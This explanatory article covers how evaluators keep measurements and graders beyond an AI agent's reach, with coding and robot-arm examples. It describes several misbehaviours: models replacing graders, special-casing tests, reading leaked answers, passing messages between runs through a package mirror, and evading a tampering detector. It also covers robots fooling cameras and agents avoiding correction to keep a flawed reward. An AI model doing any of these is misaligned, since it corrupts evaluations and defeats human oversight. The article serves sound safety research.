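# Keeping ground-truth measurements outside an agent's causal reach

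## What it means to keep a measurement out of an agent's reach

An AI agent works on a task over many steps and chooses each step based on the result of the last. Many agents are language models with software that lets them run commands, edit files or use a browser. Others are learned controllers that move robots. Developers measure agents to reward them during training, and evaluators measure them to compare systems and decide which to deploy. Both uses depend on high scores coming from work done well.

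That assumption can fail because the measurement is part of the same world in which the agent acts. An agent that can alter a test file or a camera used to measure its work may get a good score without doing the task. The remedy studied here is to place the parts of the measurement so that the agent can change the score only by changing the outcome being measured. "Ground truth" means the actual outcome, or the best available measurement of it. An agent's causal reach is everything it can change, directly or through programs, services, objects or people.

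### From outcome to score

Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls, from its outcome, which is the state of the world that the task should bring about. A flight-booking agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent's statement is weak evidence because the agent writes it, and the database entry is better evidence only if the agent cannot create one without making a real booking.

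Several steps lie between an outcome and a score. Metrology calls the physical version a *measuring chain*, and JCGM's international vocabulary of the field gives the example of a microphone, an attenuator, a filter, an amplifier and a voltmeter. An AI agent's measurement chain is longer, because something also has to judge the reading. A sensor registers a trace of the outcome, and transmission carries the reading to a log, which stores it. A grader, which may be a program, a model or a person, turns the stored evidence into a pass, a fail or a number. A report then delivers that verdict to the people who act on it.

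*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) uses a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering jobs, as its running example. A coding agent must extend the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language, so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which picks every second letter, returns "ace". The agent works in a sandbox, which the US standards agency NIST describes in its glossary entry *Sandbox* as a restricted, controlled execution environment. The sandbox is often a container, which has its own files and processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, so it is more strongly separated from the host. After the agent stops, the tests run expressions in the modified interpreter and compare the results with the expected values.

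The robot example comes from *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that tests robot controllers around the clock. A WidowX arm works at a small tabletop scene while a webcam films it from above. In the drawer task, the controller moves the arm for a fixed number of steps. A vision-language model, which takes both an image and text as input, then receives a camera image with the question of whether the drawer is open, and answers yes or no. Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned this model on about 1,000 images of successes and failures. Another learned controller resets the scene for the next trial. The score is the success rate over all trials. When resets keep failing, the software calls a person, which happened about three times in 24 hours.

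| Link | Coding agent | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor: registers a trace of the outcome | The test run that collects the interpreter's results. Benchmark authors write it, but the agent's code runs beside it and can interfere. | The webcam. Lab staff place it; the arm could knock it or block its view. |
| Transmission: carries the reading | An output stream or result file. Other programs in the same container may be able to write to it. | A cable and image software. Staff control both; the arm matters only if the cable lies within its range. |
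| Log: stores the evidence | Test output and transcript. If they sit on the agent's machine, the agent can edit them. | Images and yes/no labels. Anyone with access to the lab's computer can edit them; the arm cannot. |
| Grader: issues the verdict | The comparison with "ace". An agent can replace it if it runs where the agent has write access. | The fine-tuned model. Whoever supplies its training images can change it; the arm can change only what it receives. |
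| Report: delivers the verdict | The benchmark score. The evaluator controls it, unless the agent can reach the results file. | The success rate for the person who submitted the controller. The lab controls it. |

The coding agent can reach far more of its measurement chain than the robot arm can. A robot controller outputs motions, so its influence extends roughly as far as the arm can reach. Zhou and colleagues also confine the arm to a fixed workspace to prevent damage, and the same boundary can keep it away from a camera. A coding agent outputs programs, which have effects wherever they are run, and the evaluator usually has to run them to grade them. DeepSWE's grading uses a separate environment for the tests, but it applies the agent's changes there first, so any file the agent added is present when the tests start. A robot controller that could also run commands on the lab's computer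 would no longer be limited by the arm's reach.

Designers respond by dividing the system into a trusted side, which they assume the agent and its code cannot change, and an untrusted side. Houlamy and colleagues put the agent, its files and the whole environment that runs its code on the untrusted side. They keep the hidden data, meaning expected answers such as "ace" and unreleased test inputs, on the trusted side. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) divides the system similarly. The agent may read, write and run anything inside its sandbox, including the visible tests. It cannot reach the host machine, the hidden checks, the program on the host that signs a record of every tool call, or the copy of the workspace that the host takes after the container stops.

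An evaluator who calls a component "trusted" is making an assumption that may be wrong. Houlamy and colleagues assume that containers and virtual machines enforce their configured boundaries, while acknowledging that capable agents have escaped from containers. Ghosh assumes that the signing keys stay on the host and admits that outsiders have only the author's word for it. Trusted components don't have to be secret. In Houlamy and colleagues' design, the grading code may be public, and only the hidden data and each run's random seed must stay confidential.

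### Tampering and gaming

Tampering means changing the measurement chain so that it no longer tracks the outcome. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model under test replaced the grader with a program that would accept any submission, even an empty file. The underlying fault was that the grader was stored where the model could modify it.

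An agent that games a measurement leaves the measurement chain intact and exploits a badly chosen measure. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised that face without any stacking. The height was real and the reward function computed it correctly, so protecting the sensor would not have helped.

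Gaming also occurs in both running examples. Ghosh gave coding agents tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, every time by writing a special case into its solution to fit the faulty test, without changing the tests or the grading software. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to open the middle drawer sometimes opened another one, and a reward model working from camera images gave this a high score.

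Now suppose the arm holds a photograph of an open drawer in front of the webcam. The arm hasn't altered the camera, the cable or the grader, and the camera still records whatever is in front of it. Described this way, the arm has only found an image that the grader scores highly, which sounds like gaming.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) consider this case in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and classify it the other way. Their classification depends on the relation between the grader's input and the features of the world that matter to the task. They define that relation, loosely by their own account, by what would happen to the input if somebody changed the feature. With the photograph in place, opening or shutting the drawer would not change the image. The input no longer tracks the outcome, so the photograph is tampering. It is also spoofing, which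 means feeding a sensor or record a false signal that passes as real. When the arm opens the wrong drawer, opening the right one would still change the image, so that case remains gaming.

The test leaves some cases unsettled. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent in a grasping task that learned to fool the human evaluator by hovering its hand between the camera and the object. Unlike a photograph, the hand belongs in the scene, but from that angle a grasp and a near miss look much alike. It is hard to say whether the agent interfered with the camera's view or exploited a weakness it already had.

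The literature does not use "gaming" and "tampering" consistently. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from reward tampering in their introduction, but later call tampering with a reward function's input a kind of gaming. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, groups two different behaviors under "grader gaming". One is disabling assertion checks, which Houlamy and colleagues count as tampering. The other is crashing a target server in a security exercise instead of exploiting the intended flaw, which leaves the grader untouched. An evaluator who reads only the combined figure cannot tell which fix is needed. Moving the grader out of an agent's reach stops the agent from replacing it, but does not help with the Lego block, for which the designers need a better definition of success.

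Neither word implies a motive. NIST argues that a measurement loses validity when a solution departs from what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule.

### Why total isolation is impossible

At least one causal path from an agent to its score has to stay open, because the score should depend on the outcome and the outcome should depend on the agent. Cutting the agent off from everything would prevent tampering but also stop it from doing any work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish wanted from unwanted paths for agents that learn from reward. On the wanted path, the agent's action changes the state of the world, and that state determines the reward. Unwanted paths run from the action through the code of the reward function, or through the link between the world and what the reward function observes. Causal diagrams show each path separately.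 The practical aim is to close every path except the one through the outcome.

Limiting an agent's physical abilities helps keep a measurement out of its reach. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues built a robot whose three motors can only move a joystick and press its fire button. A separate device runs the game and displays the reward as coded markers on a screen, which a camera reads. The robot has no part that can cover the lens or touch the screen. But the joystick has to stay connected to the game, and an agent may be able to use that connection in ways the designers did not intend. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets certain sequences of ordinary moves execute arbitrary code. A capable agent could in principle use a similar bug to set its score directly through the joystick. Coding agents present the same difficulty in a more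 ordinary form, because the work they submit is itself a program.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working indefinitely as agents grow more capable, and they prefer to design agents that have nothing to gain from tampering. Krakovna and colleagues support this worry by pointing out that every specification of a task exists physically somewhere, in a computer's memory or a person's head, so an agent at work in the real world might affect it. This is a serious objection to relying on isolation permanently, but a weaker one to using it now. An evaluator can move a grader to another machine without any say in how somebody else trained the agent, but needs that say to redesign the agent's incentives.

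### Three kinds of access

An agent may be able to write to the measurement chain, read protected answers, or influence the chain through a shared service or a person. Each of these paths needs to be closed, and a defence that works against one may do nothing against another.

Write access covers replacing a grader, editing a log and knocking a camera askew. It also covers interfering with the human feedback or labelled examples that many graders learn from. Everitt and colleagues treat interference with that feedback as a way of tampering with the reward function itself. In the drawer task, the 1,000 training images therefore need as much protection as the finished model. File permissions, separate machines and physical barriers all restrict write access.

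They do little against an agent that reads the expected answers. An agent that finds the expected value "ace" can make the interpreter return it for that one expression and never implement slices. Every link of the chain works as designed, but the verdict doesn't show whether the feature exists. Hamin and Edelman call this solution contamination. Searching old transcripts, they found successful solutions that relied on it in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The effect can be much larger where agents can find answers by searching the web. NIST cites a finding by the company Scale AI that performance fell by about 15% when evaluators blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. The defence is to keep hidden data out of every environment the agent controls. This matters where a copied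 answer can stand in for the work. The drawer task hardly needs it, because an agent that knows the grader's question must still open the drawer.

Influence through a shared service is harder to rule out, because the agent often needs the service. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used the shared credentials of a package mirror, a local store of software for installation, to leave messages for other runs. A list of permitted network destinations could not have prevented this, because the mirror was on the list. Houlamy and colleagues compared eight evaluation frameworks, including their own, and found that none fully prevents misuse of a permitted service.

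People can also be the shared element. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent and is instructed to give each customer a link for rating its performance. Some simulated customers are friendly and satisfied, while others are belligerent and dissatisfied. The test measures how much more often the model omits the link for the dissatisfied ones. An agent that does this chooses who can rate it, even though every rating it receives is genuine. The operator could prevent this by having separate software send the link to every customer. The agent would still conduct the conversations that customers rate, and flattery may earn it the same rating as good service.

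## Which causal paths must be cut

A causal influence diagram shows the paths from an agent's action to its score, so a designer can check them one at a time. Its arrows join variables and never form a loop. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantity it maximises, and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means one variable may affect another, while an arrow into a square means only that the agent has that information when it decides.

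Everitt and colleagues use these diagrams to model reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. To the wanted path from action through state to reward, they add two variables that most models hold fixed. Sensor parameters determine how a state becomes an observation, and reward-function parameters determine how an observation becomes a reward. In the drawer task, the sensor parameters would include the webcam's position and anything held over its lens. The reward-function parameters would be the internal weights of the model that judges the image. If the agent can affect both, three routes lead from its action to its reward:

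- action → state → observation → reward
- action → sensor parameters → observation → reward
- action → reward-function parameters → reward

The designer wants the agent to use only the top path. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the other two with a small grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, certain tiles switch the reward for each kind of object between plus one and minus one. An agent that maximises reward makes both rewards positive and then pushes rocks as well as diamonds into the goal area. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera, and it gets the most reward by filling its view with them.

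### What a diagram can rule out

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a chain of forward-pointing arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. If no chain leads from the decision to the webcam's position, the agent cannot move the webcam, and if no chain leads from that position to the reward, the agent gains nothing by moving it. In both cases the incentive is absent from every system that fits the diagram, whatever its numerical details.

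A complete chain proves only that at least one system fitting the diagram has the incentive. The system at hand may lack it, for example because the arm is too weak to shift the webcam or the grader gives the same answer from any angle. Everitt and colleagues mention the extreme case of a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every state, so the agent gains nothing by altering it. A designer can therefore use a diagram to show that an incentive is absent, but not that one is present. A diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger.

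The designer also has to know every arrow that belongs in the causal diagram. An evaluator who thought of the shared package mirror only as a source of software would have drawn no arrow from one run to another, and so would have missed a path that agents actually used.

### A condition on the measurement

Evaluators often know little about an agent's incentives and mainly need to know whether its score is sound. Let A be what the agent does in a run, O the outcome, and M the measurement that ends up in the report. Causal theory writes do(A=a) for an intervention that makes the agent act in a particular way, a. Some routes from A to M pass through O, and others avoid it by way of the sensor, the log or the grader. Knowing O blocks the routes that pass through it. Once we know that the drawer is open, the way the arm opened it should tell us nothing more about the verdict. Knowing O does not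 block the routes around it. If the evaluator has closed all of those, then

P(M | O, do(A=a)) = P(M | O) for every a.

In words, runs with the same outcome have the same chance of each verdict, whatever the agent did. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses almost the same equation to define task-focused actions, which affect observations only by changing the state.

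The condition permits errors. Let s(a) be the chance that behaviour a succeeds, t the chance that a success passes, and f the chance that a failure passes. The pass rate is then

s(a) × t + (1 − s(a)) × f = f + (t − f) × s(a).

The condition makes t and f the same for all agents. If t is larger than f, an agent that succeeds more often also passes more often, even if every score is somewhat wrong. The condition alone does not ensure that t is larger than f, because a grader that passes everything also satisfies it.

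The derivation also assumes that nothing else connects the outcome to the measurement. Task difficulty may violate this assumption, for example if hard tasks have looser tests than easy ones. A weak agent succeeds mostly on easy tasks, so its successes face different tests from a strong agent's. The verdicts will then differ even when the outcome is the same and neither agent has tampered with the tests. Evaluators can deal with this by giving every agent the same tasks and comparing verdicts task by task. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) describes a related bias in judging single steps of a run. A judge who sees the later steps and the final result is conditioning on consequences of the step being judged, and the paper predicts that this judge will put too much weight on later steps.

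### How a few false passes reverse a ranking

In a hypothetical example, two agents each attempt 1,000 runs, and the grader makes no mistakes of its own. Agent X succeeds in 400 runs and fails in 600. It fakes a pass in 10% of its failures, which adds 60 passes and raises its measured success rate to 46%. About 13% of its 460 passes are therefore false. Agent Y fakes no passes and succeeds in 440 runs, so its measured rate is 44%. X ranks two points above Y, although its true success rate is four points lower. X would tie with Y by faking only 40 of its 600 failures, or one in fifteen.

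If a careless grader instead wrongly passed 10% of all failures, regardless of the agent, and neither agent faked anything, X would still report 46%, but Y would report 49.6%. Both scores would be too high, but their order would be right, even though Y would now have 56 false passes, nearly as many as X. The ranking reversed in the first case because the error rate depended on the agent.

Researchers who study people have met the same problem. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* gives the example of an experiment in which participants who hear a claim from a scientific authority report more trust than they feel, to make a good impression. The treatment changes their answers but not their beliefs. The article offers no easy remedy. Investigators could adjust the results if they knew the size of the error, but an evaluator who has only the figures 46% and 44% does not know it.

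When the score is also a training reward, the agent can learn to depend on the error. Africa and Ting give a short proof. Suppose a manipulating action always earns the full reward of 1, while honest work earns at most r < 1. Then manipulating now gains at least 1 − r over working honestly now, because no future can be better than full reward at every step.

One experiment tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which answered a question and then graded their own answers. In one condition that grade was the reward, and in another the models still graded themselves but the reward came from an external measure. On one-sentence news summaries, when Llama's own grade was the reward, its reward reached about 0.95 and its accuracy was about 0.05. A control model with an external reward and no self-grading scored about 0.20 on both. Cutting the path from grade to reward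 did not make the grades accurate, even though the models no longer gained anything by inflating them. On summaries, the grades still exceeded accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when they set the reward.

### What the condition leaves uncovered

A poorly chosen outcome can still satisfy the condition. If O is the height of the red Lego block's bottom face, the measurement tracks O whether the agent stacks the block or flips it over, but O is the wrong thing to measure.

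Whether a leaked answer breaks the condition depends on how the evaluator defines O. In a hacking challenge, for example, the agent might have to submit a secret string. If O is submitting the right string, an agent that found the string online has achieved O and the pass is correct, but the evaluator would be wrong to conclude that the agent can break into the target. For the ABS interpreter, O is better defined as working slices in general. An agent that copies "ace" into a special case would then pass without achieving O, which breaks the condition even though the agent changed nothing in the measurement chain.

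The condition also leaves open when O becomes final and whose actions count as A. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed sequences of agent actions against a local service that carried out each write after a delay of up to a quarter of a second. Scoring as soon as the agent stopped recorded 50 successes in 200 runs, while waiting for the writes to finish recorded 200. In a second test, pairs of runs used the service one after the other, and the first run's delayed write changed the second run's score in 150 of 200 pairs when they shared stored values. It changed no scores when each run had its own storage, or when the evaluator waited for the write, reset the service and checked the reset. Because the delays were built into the service, these results show that late writes can change scores but not how often this happens in practice. An evaluator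 who wants to treat runs as separate trials must also cut the causal paths between them.

### Rewards stored in blocks

Most simulated training environments cannot show tampering, because they deliver the reward through a channel that the agent has no way of touching. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, drop that assumption. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward function. Their *corrupt feedback* version keeps the true reward function for evaluation only. At each step the agent takes an action and may also send a query, for example about how good some action would be. A feedback provider answers it. Before the agent reads the answer, a corruption function may alter it:

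observed feedback = c(next state, query, true feedback).

The agent's action helps determine the next state, which creates an unwanted causal path from the action to the feedback the agent learns from, so the agent can change that feedback.

REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world with no separate reward channel. It stores each feedback value as the distance between two blocks along one axis, and the agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object. Moving the offset block corrupts a single reading, while moving the base block also corrupts all later readings, because the software keeps positioning the offset block relative to where the base block started. Researchers measure corruption by comparing the value written to the blocks with the value read back.

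Kumar and colleagues treat failure in REALab as a strong warning but take little reassurance from success. The blocks play no part in the tasks, and in some experiments the agents never discovered tampering when the blocks were too far away, so the researchers had to adjust the distance. By contrast, an assistant that depends on its user's ratings could hardly avoid affecting those ratings, since it has to talk to the user to do its job.

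### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) uses REALab to test a training method that tolerates corrupt feedback. The method replaces reward with approval, a supervisor's rating of an action, including its long-term consequences, so the agent maximises approval one step at a time without planning for future approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It performs one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

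Suppose that pushing a block adds 50 to whatever feedback the agent reads next. An ordinary agent receives the 50 as feedback on pushing the block and learns to do it again. A decoupled agent may instead have been asking for feedback on picking up an apple, so the 50 counts toward that action. Over many steps, every action it asks about receives the same bonus on average, so the bonus doesn't change which actions the agent prefers.

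In policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, adding a constant bonus c to the approval does not change the expected update. Each update multiplies the observed approval by the direction that would make the queried action more likely, so the bonus adds c times the average of those directions. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the answer for every query.

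In the main experiment, the agent gathered small apples worth 1 each and could unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampered if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The table gives results for policy gradients and for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and favours the one with the highest value.

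| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

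The last row is the baseline. An agent whose reward doesn't depend on the blocks has no reason to move them, so its 6% probably reflects accidental knocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that figure, but most of the drop from 78% already appeared with approval without decoupling. Those agents gathered apples as intended and tampered only when their route took them close to a block.

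Penalizing detected tampering can teach an agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that it had not seen before. But when Uesato and colleagues trained a new agent against it, that agent found a form of tampering that the detector missed, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These figures average only two training runs per method, and the supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to rate actions the agent never takes, and training took roughly 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about those same actions. An example would be an assistant persuading its user that persuasion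 is helpful.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) develops step-by-step approval for language models. Its agent also maximises only the immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. A causal influence diagram shows that the agent still has an incentive to control the current reward and approval, but not later ones. In one test, a simulated agent was supposed to push a single block into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected the block going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice, but the MONA agent did not. In another test, a language model wrote test cases and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests and poor code, while MONA produced better code from the same feedback.

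MONA's protection disappeared when approval depended on results. In a loan-application task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen copy of a model finish the job and scoring its decision. The agent learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen model. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step cheating, such as writing the expected outputs into the code, or misleading the overseer directly. It can miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the risks from those systems limited.

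### Removing access or removing the incentive

Removing an agent's access to a sensor or grader deletes the causal arrow from the agent's actions to that component. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that work in long loops. A separate evaluator decides when the loop ends by examining the state of the world instead of the agent's account of its work. Developers can also collect all the feedback before the agent starts learning. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent trained only on such data has little chance to corrupt its feedback, although they expect most real projects to alternate between collecting data and learning. Both methods assume that the boundary holds and that the designer has found every arrow. They are weakest when the agent's job requires contact with the people who supply the feedback.

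Removing the incentive to tamper leaves the agent able to do so but changes what it maximises, so that tampering brings no gain. In current-reward-function optimization, the agent predicts future states and scores them all with the reward function it has now. Replacing the function tomorrow therefore adds nothing to the total that the agent maximises today. An ordinary agent would count the rewards issued by whatever function is in place when each state arrives, so it could gain by replacing the function.

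Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of this agent. The first takes into account that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour, so it has an incentive to preserve its current function, mistakes included. In the grid world, where the initial function wrongly rewards rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and gathers rocks. The second plans as if its reward function will never change, so it neither seeks nor resists correction, and it ends up gathering diamonds. For the same reason, it will not protect a good reward function from accidental damage.

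Both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could inspect it, the agent might gain by changing it to win their cooperation. Both also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in place. The version that plans for changes must also assume that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

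None of this protects the sensor. An arm that scores future images with today's grader still gains by holding up a photograph of an open drawer to the camera. Belief-based rewards address this by scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of the raw image. An arm that has just put up the photograph has reason to believe the drawer is still shut, so it earns nothing. For this to work, observations must sometimes reveal the drawer's real state, or the agent has no reason to represent it. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it counts some of them as success by mistake, the agent can earn reward by forming those beliefs. Further training can change how a model encodes its beliefs, and a reward function designed for the old encoding may then reward the wrong thing.

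In another approach, the agent treats the intended reward function as unknown and the user's corrections as evidence about it. Under assumptions similar to those above, the agent's only incentive to influence the corrections is to make them more informative. This is usually desirable, but it could lead the agent to press the user for answers. The designer must also specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to what the user wants, and if that specification is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction.

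Everitt and colleagues derive these results for idealised agents and leave practical algorithms to later work. The experiments with decoupled approval and MONA are closer to practice, but they also cover only the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Africa and Ting suggest that a model aware of its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward. Cutting access, for example by mounting a camera beyond the arm's reach or running the tests apart from the grader, does not depend on ruling out either possibility.

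## Robots that mislead the cameras scoring them

Mounting a camera beyond a robot's reach stops the robot from moving it, but the robot still controls much of what the camera records. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about training agents without a hand-written reward function, describes an early example. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one in which the agent came closer to the goal. Software fitted a reward function to these choices, and the agent learned by trial and error to maximise it. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, made in less than an hour.

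The same method produced the robot described earlier, whose hand hovered between the camera and an object and only appeared to grasp it. The evaluator saw the scene from only one viewpoint, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) stress in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising machine learning results. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. The post reports that this dealt with the problem but gives no success rates before or after the change. It also describes the robotics tasks as simulated, so the camera was not a physical one.

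Dharna and colleagues present this as a case where training can lead a model to deceptively shape what a person sees. The behaviour could also have a simpler explanation, since hovering takes less skill than grasping and training reinforced whatever looked right to the evaluator. The agent responded to the evaluator only indirectly, by maximising a function that was fitted to the evaluator's choices and reproduced the evaluator's mistake.

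### How a learned model becomes the grader

In simulation, a short program can usually grade a robot by reading the exact positions of objects from the physics engine. On a physical robot, cameras provide only estimates of those positions. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of grading robots and reports that pretrained models that take both images and text have become the default substitute. Developers can fine-tune such a model on labelled successes and failures, as in AutoEval's drawer task. They can also show an existing model the video and the instruction, ask whether the robot succeeded, and use the answer as the reward.

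Some research groups build reward models meant to work for many tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on more than a million recordings of people and 21 kinds of robot. For each video frame, Robometer estimates the robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1 and the probability that it has succeeded. In an expert's recording, the training target for progress rises evenly from start to finish, and only the last frame counts as a success. Failed attempts have no natural progress scale, so Liang and colleagues also trained the model to pick which of two recordings better fits the instruction.

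During training, software sends the reward model the instruction and frames from each attempt. The training algorithm uses the resulting score to adjust the robot's policy, the learned rule that turns observations into movements. The operator writes the instruction and positions the camera, and the software selects the frames, but the policy determines most of what they show, including where the objects end up and whether the arm hides them. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note that a reaching arm may hide an object from the camera, and that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp.

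Some designs give the policy further influence over grading. In Robometer's published training recipe, an attempt ends once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6, so the policy also affects when the grader sees the last frame. Other designs grade the same images that the policy uses to choose its movements. A separate grading camera removes that overlap, but the arm can still block the camera's view.

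Wan and colleagues explain why a grader that compares robots well may fail as a training reward. When an evaluator compares finished policies that were trained without access to the score, the grader's errors tend to average out. But training on the score searches for behaviour that scores highly, so it can find even a rare kind of attempt that the grader wrongly accepts.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) observed this with a simulated arm that had to assemble a nut. An off-the-shelf vision-language model often scored the attempt as a success when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the reward rose but the arm never completed the task.

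Their remedy uses a second model to rewrite the grader's instruction. It tests each new wording on clips cut from a few expert demonstrations and keeps the wording if it improves

share of failures rejected + 0.01 × share of successes accepted.

The small weight on the second term prioritizes avoiding false passes, but it also means that a wording that makes the grader reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore repeat the search from several starting points and keep the best result. They report better learning in simulation and also trained a physical arm to put a lid on a pot. But the failures in their test clips are unfinished stretches of correct attempts. A grader can reject all of these and still accept a robot that does the right thing to the wrong object.

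### Opening the wrong drawer

A developer who measured true success would have noticed the problem with the nut immediately. CriticHack (Luo et al., October 2026) concerns a failure that grows while true success rises.

In the main task, a simulated arm must open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it starts partly open. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure if the arm fails the task and pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 mm further. In the second task, the arm must stack a bright red cube on a block of wood, and stacking a decoy cube instead counts as a wrong-object failure. Outcomes are determined from the simulator's record of joint positions and contacts. This record is an independent ground truth because the reward models receive only images and the instruction.

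Each training run started from a policy trained on demonstrations and lasted 5,040 practice attempts. Robometer received eight frames from each attempt, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the reward. In control runs, the reward was the middle drawer's actual opening. Luo and colleagues then tested every policy on the same 512 simulated trials and ran some of the policies on a Franka Research 3, a physical robot arm.

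| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong drawer in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong drawer on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| Actual drawer opening | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered frames | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

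The simulation figures average five runs each for Robometer and the drawer's actual opening, and three for each of the other rewards. Training on Robometer raised success by about 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by about 11. Training on the actual opening raised success but not wrong-drawer failures. The difference must come from the reward, because the task, starting policy and training method were the same. Three more runs of each kind gave a similar result, as did RoboReward-8B, a reward model from another research group.

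Robometer's published recipe, which also rewards progress along the way, raised wrong-drawer failures by 11 points too. In a related experiment, 89% of wrong-drawer failures triggered its rule for ending an attempt, compared with 73% of successes.

For the physical trials, Luo and colleagues matched the cabinet and camera positions to the simulation at full scale. They ran each kind of policy 120 times without further training. Robometer-trained policies opened the wrong drawer 14.2 percentage points more often than those trained on the actual opening, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. Their success rate was 6.7 points higher than the starting policy's, but the interval includes zero.

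All the learning took place in simulation, so the physical trials show only that the habit carries over to a real robot. A robot could probably also have learned it in front of a physical camera. When Luo and colleagues gave Robometer videos of the starting policy's physical trials, wrong-drawer failures scored higher on average (0.59) than successes (0.34).

### Why both usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that true success rises during training. One measure of separation is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer reached 0.85 on the starting policy's attempts. Most failures were easy to recognise, however, because the arm had made little progress with either drawer. Of 424 failures, 352 were of this kind and 72 involved the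 wrong drawer. Robometer's separation was 0.914 for the easy failures and 0.539 for the others, which gives

(352/424) × 0.914 + (72/424) × 0.539 ≈ 0.85.

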